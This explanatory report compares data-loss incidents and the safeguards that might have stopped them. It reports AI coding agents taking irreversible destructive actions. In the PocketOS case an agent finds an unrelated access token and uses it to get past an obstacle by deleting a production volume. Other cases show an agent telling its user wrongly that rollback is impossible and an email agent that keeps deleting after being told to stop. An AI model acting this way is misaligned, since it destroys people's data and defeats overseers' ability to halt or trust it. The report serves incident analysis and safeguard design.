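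Fortune relies mostly on Lemkin's posts, and doesn't name the command or say how long it took. When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it said it had panicked because its queries returned nothing. Its answer is weak evidence, because a model writes such explanations after the event. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

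The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway, manually according to Fortune and from saved checkpoints according to IT Brew. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still recover.

Masad then announced improvements to the rollback system, a planning mode that doesn't change the live code, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation seems the most valuable, because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it, whatever command it generates and whoever approves it.

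### One request, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

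The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Railway required no confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups, and Crane says both were gone in nine seconds.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token's full access and the immediate deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The nine seconds, the details of the task and the safety rules in the agent's prompt come from Crane's account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. A token limited to the staging environment should have made the request fail.

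When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his newest usable backup was three months old, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. He had used the old backup to put his customers back online. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the database as irretrievably destroyed.

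On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

The two versions are consistent because Railway had copies that Crane couldn't see. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Crane had good reason to think the data was lost, because the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on his screen and Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, Railway had recorded the earlier state, but neither Crane nor his agent had the authority to write it back.

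The 30 minutes also leave out most of the recovery time. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so his customers waited more than a day for a half-hour job. The old backup used in the meantime had no accounts for newer customers, who were still paying through Stripe, the payment provider. Anything customers entered in the old version would also have to be merged with the recovered data.

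### What other Railway customers got back

Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. After the incident, it added the same delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

The danger was known before PocketOS lost its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer posting as antjanlaban describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same request on 13 April, 11 days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, but didn't mention disaster backups. The thread records no recovery, perhaps because no usable copy existed or nobody looked for one.

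After the PocketOS incident, a customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for the same help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. An SQL command had deleted a schema, which is a group of database tables, and the business had lost its bookings and financial records, as PocketOS had. The reply was that the safeguards used for PocketOS cover the deletion of a volume, but not a command inside a database on an intact volume. The new delay doesn't help here either.

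The delay does appear to work for volumes. In the thread *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, a customer accidentally deleted a database service. Railway replied automatically that the data was still intact and that a link in an email would cancel the deletion, which was due on 12 August. The thread doesn't show whether the deletion request came through the website or a program.

### A test copy that led back to the real files

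In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds, an incident retold in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. He had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the original files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the originals.

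The cleanup also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files, and the developer had no copy on another machine. Claude Code has an undo feature, but it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands, according to the official documentation cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

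The story of the deletion comes entirely from one Reddit post that has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats it as an allegation. The mechanism is plausible, though, and resembles the leaks in Anthropic's evaluations.

### A lost television season

It is less certain that an AI agent deleted a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

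The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's explanation changed during the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then said no AI agent had acted independently and the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later, TV4 said its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff was the cause, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

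These accounts could partly overlap. If an employee gave an agent the wrong instruction, one person might blame the agent and another the employee. But TV4 hasn't published its investigation, and nobody has named the command or said how long it took. Only the failed backup is fairly clear. The loss is compensable because the raw footage survived and the producers can edit the season again, though that takes several hundred days of work.

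### 883 sites deleted by people

The Atlassian case is much better documented, because the company published a detailed review (Atlassian, 2022). Engineers wanted to remove a retired app from customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products a customer uses there. The team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and the deletion interface accepted both kinds without a warning. On 5 April 2022, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

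The script had gone through three checks:

- **Peer review.** Colleagues checked which interface the script called and how, but not whether the identifiers referred to apps or sites.
- **A test in staging.** The identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't reveal that they were the wrong kind.
- **A first run on 30 real sites.** This worked because its identifiers came from an earlier, correct list.

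The staged release therefore tested the script but not the list that later did the damage.

TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer as saying that the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. The script was mistakenly set to delete permanently, and it also ran with the wrong list.

Atlassian recovered nearly all the data from backups. By the company's account, no customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited 14 days for their sites. Each data store held many customers' data, so restoring a whole store to an earlier state would have erased recent work by customers whose sites were unaffected. Engineers had to extract just the missing data instead. They knew how to do this for one site, but had no procedure for hundreds at once.

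Their first method created new sites with new identifiers and then updated all the records that contained the old ones. It took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. On 9 April, they proposed recreating the deleted records with their original identifiers. This method removed more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site. They used it to restore 771 of the 883 sites.

The deletion also made it harder for customers to report the problem. The normal support form required a valid site address, which they no longer had, and Atlassian had lost many of their contact details. It recovered these along with the other deleted data. An owner who keeps emergency contacts on the server that an agent administers could lose them in the same way.

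### Which response could have acted in time?

| Case | Asking for another command | Holding the command | Undoing the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Doubtful if the agent had misread empty results | Yes, if software had enforced the freeze | Worked |
| PocketOS | Possibly, because the request names a volume deletion | Yes, if the reviewer had looked up the volume | Worked, but only through the provider and after more than a day |
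| 48,218 files | Doubtful without checking where the junctions led | Yes, if the reviewer had seen which files would go | No known recovery |
| Television edit | Unknown | Unknown | The backup failed |
| Atlassian | No AI model; the same team might have sent the same list | Review took place and missed the error | Worked, but took up to 14 days |

Resampling looks unlikely to have helped much here, because most of the mistakes were about what a name referred to. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. A resampled command based on the same guess could easily have been another deletion, unless the harness had first looked up the volume and added the result to the prompt. Refusing the command without explanation might even have backfired. By Crane's account, the agent had already responded to one obstacle by searching for a token to get around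 it.

Pausing would probably have been cheap. None of the cases with a known task had a deadline like that of the nearly full database server. Suppose that a minute of delay at PocketOS cost $2 of a developer's time, that the command had a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, and that the loss would be $100,000. Even a reviewer as poor as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, would justify a wait of

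(0.02 × 0.136 × $100,000) / $2 = 136 minutes

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it isn't clear whether an approval step failed or was missing. If Cursor had asked, the prompt might have shown only a request with a long identifier, which wouldn't have revealed that the volume was in production.

Atlassian's reviewers had the same difficulty with their list of identifiers. A summary reading "883 entire customer sites" would have made the error obvious. In the case of the 48,218 files, a preview could have shown that the cleanup would delete about 55,550 files instead of the intended 7,300 or so. A program could do these checks in seconds, without judging the agent's intentions.

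Interrupting would have been too late for PocketOS, because a single request caused the loss. The file deletion removed about 540 files a second, so a user who reacted after 30 seconds would already have lost about 16,000. Atlassian had more time. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, and stopping it then would have saved about 575 of the 883 sites if it was deleting them at a steady rate. But the monitoring system raised no alarm, because the script used a standard procedure, and engineers didn't connect the complaint to the script until 52 minutes after it had finished.

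A request to stop prevents losses only if it takes effect. According to TechRadar, in February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email after it had worked well on a small test inbox. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

An undo rescued most of the data in three of the five cases, a better record than the other responses. It depended on copies that the damaging command couldn't reach. In the September case, the repository was on the same computer as the files, and the deletion reached both. Copying the repository to another machine beforehand would have protected everything the developer had committed to Git.

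At PocketOS and Atlassian, a recoverable form of deletion already existed. Railway offered it on its website, and Atlassian's script had it as a setting, but the commands that did the damage bypassed it. Railway then extended its deletion delay to requests from programs. Atlassian (2022) later reported that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions and was preparing a delay for deleting whole sites.

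### What incident reports can't settle

These cases show that an agent can find and use a token intended for something else, that a test copy can lead to live files, and that careful reviewers can check the wrong thing. They don't show how often any of this happens. Estimating that would require knowing how many commands agents run on comparable systems, including those that did no harm. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible actions doesn't separate mistakes from intended actions.

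The known cases are also unusual. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, while the customer who had lost a volume 11 days earlier got one reply from Railway. When a reviewer stops a command in time, usually nobody reports it.

Incident databases can preserve an early version of events. A report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), describes PocketOS working from its three-month-old backup and expecting weeks of reconstruction. It doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data, and it dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", though April 25 was a Saturday. The OECD entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and lists "significant data loss". Anyone using these two records to count permanent losses would probably include PocketOS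 by mistake.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from such reports. Nobody tried resampling in any of these cases, so the table's verdicts on it are guesses about what a model would have done. A successful restore shows that recovery was possible in that case, but it is weak evidence that the next customer could recover.

The record of losses over-represents failures of the safeguards that people did use. Suppose that Atlassian's reviewers had caught 95 of the last 100 dangerous scripts. The public would hear about at most the five they missed.
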